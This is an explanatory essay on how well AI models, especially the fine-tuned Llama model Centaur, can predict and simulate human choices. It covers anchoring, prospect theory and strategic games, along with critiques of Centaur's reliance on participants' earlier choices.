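# Can an AI System Model Human Irrational and Unconscious Processes?

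## What would it mean for an AI system to model irrational or unconscious processes?

A computational model of behaviour uses a description of a person's situation to predict what they will do. Psychologists and economists have written such models for decades, usually one for each kind of task. More recently, researchers have trained AI systems on records of millions of human choices, so that one system covers many tasks. Some of the behaviour in those records looks nothing like careful calculation. People pay more for goods because of an irrelevant number, they decide on a hunch, and often they cannot say why. Whether an AI system can model such behaviour depends a good deal on what "model" means.

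In 2003, *Coherent Arbitrariness*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reported an experiment on how an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. The experiment showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and a box of chocolates, without prices. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. A random device could turn either answer into a real purchase. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, and the irrelevant number the anchor.

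Most later results are weaker. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, but also evidence of a reduced or null effect when the anchor was a random number. *Anchoring in economics*, by Maniadis and co-authors, pooled 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early reports, with no discernible difference when real money was at stake. Brzozowicz and Krawczyk (2022), in *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, object that most of those studies used hypothetical decisions. When they varied the stakes directly, anchors made a substantial difference only to hypothetical purchases. This is hard to reconcile with the keyboard experiment, where the purchases could be real. A good model of anchoring would have to predict both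 when the effect appears and how large it is.

### Four achievements

Four things could count as success with such a shopper. Prediction means assigning probabilities to what she will do next, such as a 70% chance that she bids above $40 if her digits are 88. Behavioural simulation means generating bids for an invented class of students, so that the spread of bids and the gap between the bids of students with high and low digits match those of real people. A process model is meant to represent the steps by which the mind gets from the digits to the bid. Influence means choosing which number to show her so that she pays more.

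A system that predicts behavior well can still simulate it badly. Over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, whatever their digits. A forecaster who has seen a student's bid for the trackball can therefore predict her keyboard bid fairly well without understanding anchoring. Simulating a student from scratch is harder, because there is no earlier bid to work from and the simulation has to reproduce the digits' effect. Conversely, a researcher may know roughly how far a group will shift but have little idea who in it will shift most. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that existing measures do not reliably capture how susceptible a given person is.

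Matching a group's behaviour also doesn't establish what process produced it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who first demonstrated anchoring, proposed in 1974 that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. If so, hurrying people should leave their estimates closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, using four studies with 898 participants and fixing their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In one study, people estimated the lengths of rivers after being given an anchor of about twice or half the true figure. Estimates were 1,567 km longer on average after high anchors than after low ones, but a two-minute limit did not significantly strengthen the effect. The hurried group did not report feeling more hurried, which weakens that study somewhat, but the other three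 found no effect of time either. According to the same paper, the main rival explanation, that an anchor brings matching facts to mind, has also failed tests. Researchers can thus produce anchoring on demand in many settings but do not agree on what causes it.

A correct account of the process also doesn't guarantee a way to influence it, because the decisive step may be impossible to reach from outside. A shop, meanwhile, can influence buyers without any theory by posting a high price, crossing it out and watching the sales. Predictions based on sales records can badly mislead a shop about how to influence buyers, because the records mix causes together. Better goods usually have higher price tags, so a system trained on the records could learn that high tags go with high payments and forecast well, but still be wrong about what happens when someone changes only the tag.

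### What makes a choice irrational

A choice is irrational only relative to a stated standard, such as the rules of probability or the maximisation of expected value. A gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 has an expected value of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected value falls to zero. Someone who cares only about the average payoff but chooses the second gamble over the first is irrational by the standard of expected value.

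Expected utility theory generalises this by replacing euros with a measure u of how much the person values each outcome. A gamble P then has the value V(P) = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives three conditions under which a person's preferences fit this formula. The person must be able to rank all the options without cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For any option ranked between two others, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good. And mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not reverse the preference between them.

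The students bidding on keyboards did not necessarily break any of these rules. A bid of $56 is as permissible as a bid of $16, and Ariely and colleagues point out that a person who remembered all her earlier choices and kept her ranking consistent would never show circular preferences. The bids are irrational only by a different standard, under which a number unrelated to the goods should not affect how much someone offers for them.

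Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, thought the usual standard of rationality was too demanding for any real decision-maker. *Rationality, bounded* (Simon, 2008) defines the idea as rational choice that allows for limits of both knowledge and computational capacity. Simon used chess as an example, since working out the best move exactly would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, so no player does it. His alternative was satisficing, which means choosing the first option that is good enough. A shopper who buys the first decent keyboard under $40 saves time but may miss a better one.

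Departing from the standard can therefore be sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Guessing violates the theory but is plainly the better policy.

Anchoring may save resources in the same way. Lieder and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, built a model in which adjusting an estimate takes time, so it can be rational to stop before reaching the most accurate answer. The model accounted for ten known findings about anchoring. They add that in ordinary conversation, a number somebody asks about is usually a clue. That explanation is hard to apply to the digits of one's own social security number, and Ariely and colleagues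 reject the interpretation of their results as a rational response to information. Null results from Röseler and colleagues count against the explanation based on time. They grant that Lieder's own experiments found heavier reliance on anchors when taking longer was penalised, but doubt that the unusual set-up measured anchoring at all. It remains unsettled whether anchoring is a rational use of limited resources or simply an error, though Savage's point does not depend on the answer.

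### Regular errors, noise and unconscious causes

Systematic deviations are departures from a standard that recur in the same direction. A model can learn them much as it learns any other pattern. Prospect theory, a formula for how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, is a well-known attempt to write several of them down. The keyboard bids show another systematic deviation, because they rose with the digits. The correlation was 0.516, so the digits accounted for about 27% of the variation in bids between students.

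Much of the other 73% presumably reflects differences in income and taste rather than choice noise, and a forecaster who knew more about the students could use those differences. Choice noise is the variation in one person's choices in the same situation that the predictor's information does not explain. To measure it, the experimenters would have had to ask the same student the same question repeatedly, under conditions as similar as possible. Even then, a changed answer need not be an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that preferences which conflict across time are no evidence of inconsistency at a single moment, since people change their minds.

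An unconscious process is a mental process that affects behaviour but that the person cannot observe or report. It is not necessarily irrational, and can be perfectly accurate. For example, most people recognise a friend's face at once but could not describe how they did it. Conscious reasoning can also go badly wrong. When asked to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 8, people sometimes multiply the first four numbers, get 24, and adjust upwards. They are aware of doing this, but such adjustments usually fall short of the correct answer, which is 40,320.

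The keyboard students fall somewhere in between. They had read their own digits and answered a question about them, so they had seen the anchor, but they may not have noticed its effect on their bids. Self-report is too limited for us to rely on simply asking them. One experiment found that even numbers flashed too briefly for anyone to see acted as anchors for price estimates made under time pressure, but Röseler and colleagues report that a later study could not replicate this. When the cause of a choice is unconscious, the person's explanation is poor training material for an AI system. The choices themselves are better, because a process that she cannot describe may still affect them in regular ways.

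### Scoring a forecast

Because a forecast consists of probabilities, researchers score a model by how much probability it gave to the choices people actually made. The usual score is the average negative log-likelihood, −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, where N is the number of choices, pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th choice made, and ln is the natural logarithm. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a model gave probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to three choices that a person actually made. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.223, 0.511 and 1.204, and their average, 0.646, is the model's score. This corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.646), or about 0.52, for the true choice. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. If the third probability had been 0.03 instead of 0.3, the score would have been 1.41 and the typical probability 0.24.

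A perfect score is zero, which requires predicting every choice correctly and with certainty. Blind guessing scores 0.693 with two options and 1.386 with four, so scores from tasks with different numbers of options are not directly comparable. Noise in people's choices keeps the score above zero. If a person picks the left-hand option 70% of the time and the forecaster has no information about when, even exactly the right probabilities give an average score of 0.611.

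Language models learn by reducing this same quantity. *Language models and psychological sciences* describes them as neural networks that learn to assign probabilities to the next word of a text, given the words before it. Training runs through an enormous body of text, at each step adjusting the network's billions of parameters so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments containing more than 10 million choices, and called the result Centaur. They left the original parameters unchanged and added a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Only the words that recorded a participant's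 response counted towards the error, so the model was trained to match people's choices and not to reproduce the instructions. The fine-tuning took about five days on a single graphics processor.

Low error in predicting people's next choices can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a person playing two slot machines has pulled the left lever eight times in a row. Predicting that she will pull it again is reasonable and requires no theory of why she likes that machine. The model receives her actual choice after every round, so if she switches, it predicts badly once and then uses the updated history for its next prediction.

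In an open-loop simulation, the model makes a choice, receives the resulting reward, and bases its next choice on its own history rather than a person's. A small error, such as switching machines slightly too often, changes which rewards it receives, and after fifty rounds its choices may look nothing like a person's. Binz and colleagues call this a much stronger test than predicting the next response. They ran it on a task that separates people who repeat choices that were rewarded from people who plan using knowledge of how the task works, and Centaur's simulated players showed a similar mixture of the two. This result does not establish what process produced the choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges the match but notes that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for the planning that some of its simulated players appear to do.

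### What "sufficiently capable" could mean

People often ask whether a "sufficiently capable" AI system could do all this, and "sufficiently capable" can mean at least three things. One is having more general ability. When Binz and colleagues applied their training method to a much smaller version of Llama, the resulting model still performed well on experiments similar to those it had trained on but generalised less robustly to unfamiliar ones, so the strength of the underlying model seems to matter. However, more general ability also means getting more answers right, and better reasoning does not by itself make a system reproduce people's mistakes.

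Modeling these processes could also mean using more data about people. Centaur's training set leans heavily towards Western, educated and wealthy populations and neglects individual differences between participants. Its developers want to add age, personality and socioeconomic status. These data may matter more than a more sophisticated model for predicting what a particular shopper will do. But if susceptibility to anchoring is as hard to measure as it seems, some of the most helpful data may not exist yet.

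The phrase can also mean matching brain activity more closely. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing a decision task better than the original Llama's did, even though Centaur was fine-tuned only on behaviour. The gain was barely detectable on scans of people reading sentences. This reading bears more directly on unconscious processes than the other two, because a scan may show traces of a process that the person cannot report. But a correlation between a network's activity and a brain's shows that the two carry some of the same information, and they could still compute their choices in quite different ways.

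## If people are irrational, why can their choices be predicted at all?

Irrational choices can be predicted when they are systematic, as many departures from expected-value maximisation are. Psychologists have studied these departures most closely in risky choice, where a person picks between options with stated payoffs and probabilities.

An 80% chance of winning $4 has an expected value of 0.8 × $4 = $3.20, which is more than a sure $3. When Kahneman and Tversky gave people a version of this choice in 1979, with hypothetical amounts a thousand times larger, most took the sure amount. They proposed prospect theory to explain such results. It keeps the general form of the expected-value formula but changes how both the payoffs and the probabilities enter it.

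### Prospect theory and the sure $3

In prospect theory, people judge a payoff as a gain or a loss from where they stand now. A value function v converts it into how much it matters to them. With the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992,

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

Because the exponent is below 1, each extra dollar counts for a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 means that a loss weighs more than twice as much as an equal gain, which psychologists call loss aversion. A weighting function w does the same job for probabilities. For gains it is

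w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

Under this formula, a 1% chance counts as about 5.5%, which may help explain why people buy lottery tickets. An 80% chance counts as only 61%, while a certainty still counts as 100%.

A gamble with a single prize is worth w(p) × v(x). The 80% chance of $4 is therefore worth 0.607 × 4^0.88 = 0.607 × 3.387, or about 2.06, and the sure $3 is worth 3^0.88, or about 2.63. The theory predicts the safe choice because it weights probabilities. With the true probability of 0.8 instead of 0.607, the gamble would be worth 2.71 and still be the better option.

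If both chances of winning are divided by four, the choice is between a 20% chance of $4 and a 25% chance of $3. The values become 0.88 and 0.76, so the formula now predicts a preference for the chance of $4. Kahneman and Tversky observed this reversal too. Someone who maximises expected utility would not reverse their preference, whatever their attitude to risk. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, preferring a sure $3 to an 80% chance of $4 means that u(3) is greater than 0.8 × u(4). Dividing both sides by four makes 0.25 × u(3) greater than 0.2 × u(4), so the same person should also prefer the 25% chance of $3. People who reverse their preference are breaking a rule of rational choice, but a formula with fixed parameters predicts the direction of the reversal.

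The formula gives each option a value, but people do not always choose the option with the higher value. Modellers usually turn values into probabilities with the softmax rule:

P(A) = e^(ηV(A)) / (e^(ηV(A)) + e^(ηV(B))).

V is the value of an option and η is the person's sensitivity to differences in value. At η = 0 every choice is a coin flip, and when η is large the person almost always chooses the option with the higher value. With η = 1, the probability of taking the sure $3 is e^2.63 / (e^2.63 + e^2.06), or about 64%. With η = 3 it would be about 85%. The probability also depends on the unit of money. If we counted the same prizes in cents and left η at 1, the safe choice would be practically certain, so modellers have to estimate η from people's actual choices.

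### What larger datasets added

For decades, researchers tested such formulas on small sets of problems. Influential papers used a few dozen pairs of gambles, and the largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, 2019) introduced a dataset, now known as choices13k, with more than 240,000 human judgements on over 13,000 problems. Participants worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

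In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used 9,831 of these problems to test which assumptions of the classic theories hold. They started from expected utility theory but let a neural network learn the utility curve from the data, instead of choosing a formula such as x^0.88 in advance. They then dropped one assumption at a time, so that each looser theory contained the stricter ones as special cases, and tested every theory on about 1,000 problems left out of the training. If dropping an assumption clearly improved the predictions, the assumption was probably wrong for these choices.

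| Theory | What may affect the value of a gamble | Problems where it predicted the majority choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned curve | Its payoffs, each passed through one curve, times their true probabilities | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, learned curves | Its payoffs and its probabilities, each passed through a curve | 82.3% |
| Unrestricted network | Anything about either gamble | 84.8% |
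| Mixture of theories | Its payoffs and probabilities, passed through curves that depend on both gambles | 84.2% |

A network that learned prospect theory's curves predicted choices better than every version of those curves that human theorists had proposed. The learned weighting curve still overweighted small and medium probabilities, but much less than the curves in most earlier work. An intermediate theory, which let a gamble's payoffs and probabilities combine in any way, improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory had improved on expected utility. The largest gain came from dropping the assumption that people value each gamble separately.

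Researchers call a choice context-dependent when the value of a gamble depends on the alternative. A $10 prize might seem large beside a gamble that pays at most $2, and small beside one that could pay $50. Peterson and colleagues tested several kinds of context. Letting a payoff's value depend on the other payoffs in its own gamble made little difference to predictions. Letting it also depend on the payoffs in the rival gamble improved them markedly, and adding the probabilities helped only slightly more. Theories of this kind can allow circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which are impossible for someone who gives each gamble a fixed value.

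An unrestricted network explains little by itself, so Peterson and colleagues built a simpler model that predicted choices almost as well. It contains two utility curves, one showing loss aversion and one treating gains and losses alike, and two probability weighting curves, one overweighting small probabilities and one leaving them unchanged. Two further networks take both gambles as input and set how much of each curve to use. The largest payoff, the smallest payoff and how much the payoffs varied best predicted which utility curve applied. On this account, prospect theory describes people well on some problems and expected utility theory on others.

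These gains are modest. Expected utility theory, which is almost 300 years old, already predicted the majority's choice on 81% of problems once it had a well-fitted curve, and removing every restriction added only about three percentage points. When there were only as many problems as earlier studies had used, human-made theories tended to predict better than the networks because they were simpler. However, *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes a prediction competition in which fairly generic machine learning beat psychological theories after training on only 210 pairs of gambles. To deal with scarce data, Bourgin combined the two approaches, training a network on artificial choices generated by a psychological theory before training it on human ones.

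### How much of the predictable part does a theory capture?

It is hard to tell whether 85% is a good score without knowing how well any predictor could do. Calling 55% of stock movements correctly would be a great success, while the same score for the movements of the Earth would be dismal. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a measure that allows for this:

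completeness = (E₀ − E_T) / (E₀ − E_best).

E₀ is the prediction error of a simple baseline, E_T is the theory's error, and E_best is the error of the best available predictor using the same information. Completeness is therefore the error the theory removes divided by the error the best predictor removes. A theory no better than the baseline scores 0%, and one that matches the best predictor scores 100%.

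They applied the measure to 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich. The students considered 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes, and named the smallest sure payment they would prefer to each one, which economists call the certainty equivalent. For the 80% chance of $4, the 1992 parameters imply a certainty equivalent of about $2.27. The baseline prediction was each lottery's expected value. The best predictor was a lookup table that used the average of other participants' answers to the same lottery.

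The mean squared error was 103.81 for the baseline, 65.58 for the lookup table and 67.38 for prospect theory. Prospect theory's completeness was therefore (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58), or 95%, compared with 11% for expected utility theory. The fitted value function was almost a straight line, so nearly all of prospect theory's advantage came from its weighting of probabilities, as in the worked gamble. Most of the baseline's error remained even with the lookup table, because different students gave different answers to the same lottery, and a predictor given only the lottery must make the same prediction for all of them.

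Prospect theory's 95% score comes from Zurich students who priced one lottery at a time, so the effect of a rival gamble had little chance to appear. This may explain the apparent conflict with choices13k, where looser theories clearly beat prospect theory. Fudenberg and colleagues warn that the 95% may not hold for more complicated lotteries. A high score can also reflect a formula flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) raises this possibility for a three-parameter version of prospect theory, which was also 95% complete on 25 of these lotteries.

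Completeness varies much more widely in other kinds of behaviour. For people trying to produce random coin flips, the best theory Fudenberg and colleagues tested was only 24% complete. Games fall in between, and completeness there depends heavily on the game.

### Predicting choices in games

In a strategic game, the result of one player's choice depends on what another player does. Suppose option A gives you 40 points if your opponent plays C and 10 if she plays D, while option B gives you 20 either way, and she gets more points from D whatever you do. If you consider her incentives, you expect D and choose B. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium because neither player could gain by changing only their own choice. If you ignore her incentives and treat C and D as equally likely, A seems to give you 25 points on average, so you choose A. Game theorists call this level-1 thinking. A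 level-2 player expects the other player to think at level 1 and chooses the best response.

Fudenberg and colleagues examined 23,137 first moves in 486 games with three options per player. They tested a theory in which players think at different levels, and it always predicted the level-1 choice, which is the best option against an opponent who picks at random. In 359 games where no option was worse than another regardless of the opponent's move, this prediction was wrong 49% of the time. Random guessing would have been wrong two thirds of the time, and a lookup table was wrong 41% of the time. The theory therefore achieved 68% of the lookup table's improvement over guessing, a measure called completeness. Completeness was 67% in another set of games, where players could together have earned much more by avoiding the choices that such reasoning recommends, and 97% in games where the level-1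 choice looked far better than the alternatives.

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study to find out what was missing. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, reports 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games with two options per player. The 4,673 participants met a new opponent in every game and got no feedback between games, so they could not learn from experience. Nash equilibrium was 24% complete, while a model that combined level-1 thinking, softmax noise and risk aversion was 82% complete with the same parameters for every game.

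Zhu and colleagues then let neural networks set those parameters separately for each game, based on its payoffs, and completeness rose to 97%. Keeping everyone at level 2 but varying the noise from game to game did almost as well, at 96%. In the softmax rule, this means η is higher in easy games, where people respond reliably to their incentives, and lower in hard games, where they respond more erratically. The noise is partly predictable, because a forecaster who sees the payoffs can tell which games will produce the most erratic choices.

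The result also held in new games. Zhu and colleagues built an index of each game's complexity from the payoffs alone and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants. Participants took longer and felt less sure of their choices in games that scored higher on the index. The correlations were weak, at 0.23 and 0.24, so the index captures only a small part of what makes a game feel difficult. The completeness figures define 100% as matching the team's own neural network, so they would all fall if someone built a better predictor.

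### Does what a model learns carry over to other people?

The choices held out of training in all these tests mostly came from the same experiment as the training data. A forecaster usually wants to predict other people facing other options. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of prediction using certainty equivalents from 44 groups of participants, drawn from 14 papers. It compared expected utility and prospect theory with two flexible machine-learning methods with no economic theory built in.

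When trained and tested within one group, each machine-learning method beat both economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. Prospect theory's error was on average 1.06 times that of a random forest, a flexible method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. When trained on one group and tested on another, the random forest was sometimes as accurate as prospect theory but could be much less accurate. Leaving out the most extreme 5% of cases at each end, prospect theory's error ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 times the best achievable error, and the random forest's ranged from 1.02 to 6.42 times.

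Differences between the lotteries caused most of this failure. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had faced the same lotteries, the gap between the methods almost disappeared. The random forest predicted new people's choices well, but it did badly when prizes and probabilities were unlike those in its training data, where prospect theory's formula still applied. Training on three groups instead of one also narrowed the gap, so broader data can partly make up for the lack of a theory.

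*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared choices13k with data from laboratory experiments in which 446 participants faced 150 problems. Networks trained on either dataset predicted choices in the other less accurately than in their own. A network fitted to the laboratory data typically missed the share of people choosing a gamble by about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems, but by about 17 points on choices13k.

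Laboratory and online participants differed most when one gamble was plainly better. For example, a gamble that pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90% is better than one that pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%, because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount. In most problems like this, 84% to 100% of laboratory participants chose the better gamble, compared with 62% to 97% of online participants. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants were simply noisier. They adjusted the laboratory network by assuming that about 28% of online participants guessed at random and the rest chose less consistently than people in the laboratory. This reduced the typical error on choices13k from about 17 percentage points to 12 and closed more than half of the gap.

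This weakens the case for some of the networks' findings in choices13k. Prospect theory's worst predictions included problems in which one gamble was plainly inferior, and the mixture model has a special rule for these that assigns a fixed chance of choosing the worse option. Part of the model's advantage may therefore come from describing inattentive online workers. The effect of the rival gamble's payoffs may still be real, but the laboratory comparison means that its size could be different among people who are paying attention.

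### From cents to consequences

The money at stake in these experiments was often tiny. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, a participant's bonus depended on one randomly selected game and could not exceed 50 cents, so some people may not have bothered to think hard. People choosing a pension or a mortgage have much more reason to concentrate, and some deviations may shrink or disappear. For example, Brzozowicz and Krawczyk found that anchors mattered much less when purchases were real.

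The standard formula also assumes that scaling up the stakes doesn't change which option people prefer, which small gambles cannot test. Multiplying every prize by a million multiplies the value of each option by the same factor, so the same option still comes out ahead. According to the formula, someone who would give up a sure $3 for an 80% chance of $4 should also give up a sure $3 million for an 80% chance of $4 million. Many people would surely find the second choice very different. Another problem is that the softmax rule, with a fixed η, makes people almost perfectly consistent once the amounts are large enough. A modeller could adjust both parts of the formula for large stakes, but would need data on large-stakes choices.

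Prospect theory's success across 44 groups is some evidence that it describes more than the habits of one set of students. But those groups were all valuing lotteries with known odds. The method of Andrews and colleagues assumes that a new setting resembles a random draw from the settings already studied, and they accept that this is unlikely to hold for the periods before and after a policy change. Buying a house also differs from a laboratory gamble, because nobody tells the buyer the probabilities and she may spend months taking advice. Loss aversion might well affect her decision, but an estimate of 2.25 from small gambles is weak evidence about how much.

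## Can one trained model predict human choices across many experiments?

Prospect theory predicts choices between gambles, and theories of strategic thinking predict moves in games, but neither can predict how someone learns which of two slot machines pays better. Binz and colleagues built Centaur to cover all such tasks with a single model. They claim in *Nature* that it can predict and simulate human behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language". Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts a person's next choice well, but they dispute that it can simulate people and that it works in any experiment.

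### Turning experiments into text

Centaur learned from Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. Binz and colleagues transcribed the experiments by hand. In a sample transcript, a participant is offered an 80% chance of 4 points or a sure 3 points, and presses the key for the sure 3. In other transcripts, people try out slot machines, memorise letters, predict the weather from tarot cards or pick the odd one out of three objects. The team included only experiments that text could convey without losing much, so Psych-101 is biased against tasks that are hard to describe in words. A collaborative project, *Psych-201*, is now extending the dataset.

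Each transcript covers a participant's whole session, including the instructions and any feedback, and Centaur can use everything before the choice it is predicting. Much of the later dispute is about how Centaur uses the participant's earlier choices.

The parameters that the team added to Llama are low-rank adapters, a cheap way of changing a large model. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large tables of numbers, called weights. An adapter leaves a table W as it is and adds a small correction to the result:

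Y = XW + αXL₁L₂.

X is the layer's input, Y is its output and α sets the size of the correction. L₁ reduces the input to eight numbers, and L₂ expands them back to full width. If W had 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it would contain 64 million numbers. L₁ and L₂ together would contain 128,000, or 0.2% as many, which is close to the 0.15% for Llama as a whole. Because W stays the same, Centaur keeps what Llama learned from ordinary text, including what a slot machine is and why people would want points.

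Psych-101 contains about 254 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 24 for every choice. The team calculated the training error only on participants' responses. Otherwise, most of the training would have gone into predicting the wording of instructions and the payouts of slot machines. The team went through the data once because longer training led to overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of the training data that do not recur elsewhere.

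### New participants and new experiments

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with the original Llama and with specialised models from psychology, such as prospect theory for gambles. They also ran three tests on material not in Psych-101. In the table, lower scores are better, and the figures in brackets are the typical probabilities the scores imply for people's actual choices.

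| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 (0.64) | 0.58 (0.56) | 0.56 (0.57) |
| New cover story | 0.51 (0.60) | 0.63 (0.53) | 0.61 (0.54) |
| New task structure | 0.42 (0.66) | 0.62 (0.54) | 0.98 (0.38) |
| New kind of task | 1.65 (0.19) | 1.92 (0.15) | None available |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised models did in all but one experiment. The gain was about 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a small effect. This gain seems to come from the human data. Other developers had fine-tuned Llama for following instructions, role-play or reasoning, and none of those versions predicted people better than the original model.

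Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each participant separately, but Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters for everybody. Prospect theory with fixed parameters cannot account for one participant hating risk and another enjoying it, whereas Centaur can infer each participant's attitude to risk from the earlier choices in the transcript.

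The tests on new material vary in difficulty. The test with a new cover story used a learning task that Psych-101 presents as a spaceship trip to find treasure, but replaced the spaceship with magic carpets. The test with a new structure used a game with three slot machines, where Psych-101 had games with two and with more than three. Centaur did well on it, but the specialised model was easy to beat. That model's parameters came from a game with two machines, and it gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 0.38, barely better than guessing among three. The test with a new kind of task used logical reasoning questions modelled on the American law school admission test. Centaur beat Llama there too, but it gave people's actual answers a typical probability of only 0.19.

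Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six more experiments that were not in Psych-101, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur scored better than Llama in all six, although in a long sequential decision task the difference was small enough to be chance. These tests are good evidence that the training carries over to unfamiliar experiments, but weaker evidence that Centaur predicts people accurately in all of them.

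The 64% accuracy often quoted for Centaur comes from a single game, in which the player predicts what somebody else will do in four economic games. Centaur took the player's role. It was right 64% of the time when the other party was human and 35% of the time when the other party was an artificial agent with matched statistics, and human players had shown a similar gap. The 64% therefore measures how well a simulated participant played one game, not how often Centaur predicts participants correctly. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, for example, gives the figure as up to 64% across a series of experiments. Its resemblance to the typical probability of 0.64 is a coincidence.

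### How much comes from earlier choices?

A noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any predictor could reach, given how much people's choices vary. Binz and colleagues estimated it for two experiments, the gambles of choices13k and a set of choices between money now and money later. Centaur scored well above the ceiling in both, which is possible because the standard estimate ignores patterns across a session that Centaur can use. When the team made it predict each choice in isolation, Centaur did only as well as the specialised models, reaching about half of the estimated ceiling. Its advantage in these two experiments therefore came from using the same person's earlier choices.

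Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that this is true much more widely. They tested Centaur separately on the task description and the history of choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models when its input contained no psychological task, and it underperformed in other tasks when they removed the history. They conclude that Centaur may have learned a shortcut that doesn't depend on the task.

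Whether "shortcut" is a fair word depends on what the model is for. A person's earlier choices are legitimate evidence for forecasting, and they may also contain traces of psychological processes. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) points out that people can repeat a choice because of what they have learned about the rewards, because they tend to repeat choices whatever the outcome, or both. But an experimenter who wants to know what people would do if the rewards changed needs a model that distinguishes between these causes.

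Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, edited the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one of these tasks, participants learn which trees grow well in which garden by accepting or rejecting one tree at a time. Liu and Ding deleted the instructions in one condition and, in another, replaced them with an order to output the letter J every time, no matter what else the text contained. In the harshest condition, they deleted everything except the choices.

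Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading. It beat them on two when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They also report that it scored significantly better on the original transcripts than on any of the edited ones, so it makes some use of the text they removed.

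The order to output J is less damaging than it first appears, because Liu and Ding scored Centaur on how well it predicted real participants, who had never received that order and pressed whichever key they liked. A human forecaster who read the order and then saw the participant ignore it dozens of times would ignore it too. Deleting the instructions also leaves plenty of clues, because the rest of the transcript describes each tree and how many points it earned. The version with only the choices is harder to dismiss, because nothing in it reveals the task, yet Centaur still beat the specialised models, which had full knowledge of the task, half the time.

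Removing text from the transcripts hurts predictions more on some tasks than on others. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) scored Centaur and other models after removing the instructions, then also what participants saw and the feedback they got, and finally everything but the responses. On the gardening task, the score (lower is better) was still 0.49 without the instructions, but masking the trees and the points raised it to 0.69, the same as guessing. On one task with two slot machines, the score rose from 0.40 with the full transcript to 0.55 with only the responses, so the pattern of choices alone provided about half of the improvement over guessing.

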